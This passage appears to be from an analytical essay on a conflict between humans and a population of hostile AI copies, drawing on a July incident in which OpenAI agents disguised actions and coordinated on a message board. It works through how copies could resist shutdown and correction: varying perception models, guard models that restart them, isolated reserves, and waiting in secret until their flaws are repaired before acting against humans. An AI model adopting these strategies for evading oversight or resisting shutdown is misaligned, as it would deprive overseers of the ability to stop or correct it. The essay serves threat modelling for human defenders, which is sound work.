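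### Whether copies could vary without losing trust

Hostile copies might try to protect themselves by retraining some of their number or moving them to other models. Based on the coordination experiments, this would make them worse at converging on a plan without talking but better at spreading out. Neither change would matter much if they could talk.

Trust is a bigger problem. A retrained copy has different weights, so its fingerprint no longer matches the others', and they would have to judge its goals from its behaviour. If they feared betrayal, they might spend much of their time checking one another, or refuse to give retrained copies any power.

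Yet copies with identical weights may still behave differently. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model with the same weights more than 100 times less likely to attack the computers around it. Different weights also need not prevent cooperation. The agents that regained control on 19 July ran on a different model from the earlier agents, and they used what those agents had left behind. Copies might therefore gain less trust from being identical, and lose less from being different, than the simple trade-off implies.

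The copies could also avoid much of the problem by varying only their perception. Each group could use a different small model to read incoming text and pass on a summary, while the main model and its goals stayed the same. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of getting past any one reader. If every copy uses the same kind of reader, the attack has a 30% chance of reaching all of them. With ten kinds that fail independently, that chance falls to $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million, though the attack still reaches 30% of the copies on average.

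Real readers would be less independent than that. Models that learned from the same teacher tend to share weaknesses, and in Go even a change of architecture did not remove the ring flaw. Summaries would also not protect against convincing false evidence, because a good reader would pass it on accurately. Summaries would lose details too, so copies with different readers might start to disagree about the facts.

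A small group of guards could also run on a separate model and be able only to restart the main copies from stored weights, so the main copies would not need to trust them with anything else. Humans would then need one attack for the main model and another for the guards. If they had an independent 30% chance of finding each, their chance of stopping both would be 9%.

These arrangements weaken the trade-off but do not remove it, because the copies would have to give some power to systems whose goals they could not confirm by comparing weights. A reader can hide information from the copies it serves, and guards can refuse to restart them.

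### Isolated reserves and the value of a pause

The copies could keep their weights identical and still survive an attack if some of them were offline at the time. Keeping 1% of 300 million copies idle on isolated machines would reduce the population's labour by only 1%, and an input that halted all the others would leave those 3 million unaffected.

The reserve would have the same flaw, so it would have to restore the others without reading whatever had stopped them. It could load old weights onto clean machines and block all recent messages while it investigated. Humans might have a second attack ready for when it reconnected.

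The size of the reserve would matter little. If each working copy could restore one other every ten minutes, the number of working copies would double in that time. Growing from 3 million to 300 million would take about 6.6 doublings, or 66 minutes, while growing from a single survivor would take about 28 doublings, or 4.7 hours. A reserve of 3 million would therefore save less than four hours compared with a reserve of one, provided that the machines still had power and the survivors could reach them.

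Humans would have to use those hours to make recovery impossible, by cutting power and network connections, seizing machines or destroying stored weights. Even a partial stoppage could be enough if it affected the copies guarding a particular data centre. The July incident gives some idea of how long such work takes. OpenAI took several important steps within hours of recognising the problem on 20 July, but it did not stop all training and use of the main research model until 25 July, and it found the last related version on 29 July. The work took this long even though OpenAI owned the machines and the agents were not trying to keep it out of its buildings.

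OpenAI also had to investigate while it acted, and it had a business to run. People preparing for a conflict could move much faster if they learned in advance where the machines were, who could disconnect them and in what order. Without that preparation, they might gain very little from a flaw that stopped every copy for an afternoon.

### Weaknesses on the human side

Humans share some weaknesses too. They all need air, water and food, a new disease can spread among people who have no resistance to it, and a convincing lie can fool most of a country. Hostile copies could look for these weaknesses just as humans could look for theirs.

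Even if each side could devastate the other with such attacks, humans would recover more slowly, because they cannot restore the dead from a backup and developing a vaccine takes far longer than installing a filter. Copies do not catch diseases, although a pandemic would hurt them too if they still depended on people to maintain power stations and repair hardware, as they might early in a conflict.

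Humans have more variety to protect them, including different immune systems, beliefs and sources of information. They are also harder to rehearse against, because nobody can test a lie on an exact copy of a person. A hostile AI could test it on simulated people instead, but *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* suggests that they might be too alike. When the researchers told models to play 50 of the real participants, giving each one's age, sex, occupation, education and ethnicity, the models behaved more like people but still chose the same answers much more often than people did. The AI might therefore underestimate how many real people would see through its lie. Newer models, or ones with detailed records of individuals, might simulate people better.

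The AI tools that humans use for defence can also fail together. After the July attack, Hugging Face reportedly found that commercial models would not process real attack material, and had to use a Chinese model with downloadable weights instead. Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace told TechRadar that such safeguards may hold back defenders more than attackers. Filters built by separate companies had blocked the same work, and the defenders could continue only because a different kind of model was available.

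Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand very long records to read in six days on site, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It found 96 records in which agents had disguised some of their actions, but it missed others, including one by the agent that started the message board. They think the disguises were hard to follow, and nothing suggests that the model was covering for its copies. But blind spots it shared with the agents could also lead to such misses. Humans can lower this risk by having an unrelated model check the same records and by reading some of them themselves.

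### Copies that wait

Hostile copies could also avoid open conflict until they had repaired their flaws, so humans would never get to attack them while they were vulnerable.

Whether the copies benefit from waiting to repair their flaws depends on how likely humans are to discover the plan. Suppose the copies have a 40% chance of winning if they act now, and each year of repairs adds 15 percentage points. If humans have a 20% chance of discovering and stopping them each year, the copies' overall chance of success is $0.8 \times 55\%$, or 44%, after one year. It peaks at about 45% after two years and then falls. If the yearly chance of discovery is 30%, waiting one year lowers their chance of success to 38.5%, so they do better to act immediately with their flaws unrepaired. In this example, waiting stops helping the copies when the yearly chance of discovery reaches about 27%. Better monitoring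 would help humans even if it never caught the copies, because the copies would have less time to prepare.

The copies would also have trouble fixing their flaws in secret. While humans still controlled the weights, the copies could not retrain themselves without getting into the developer's systems, and each attempt would risk detection. They could write filters or leave warnings for one another, as the agents did on the message board, but the underlying flaws would remain, and humans might notice the filters and warnings. They could also try to influence the training of their successors, especially if developers used them to help train those models.

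The copies also could not easily tell when they were ready, because their search for flaws might miss any that lay in a shared blind spot. This uncertainty might lead a cautious population to wait for years, and humans could use that time to search for flaws themselves or replace the model.
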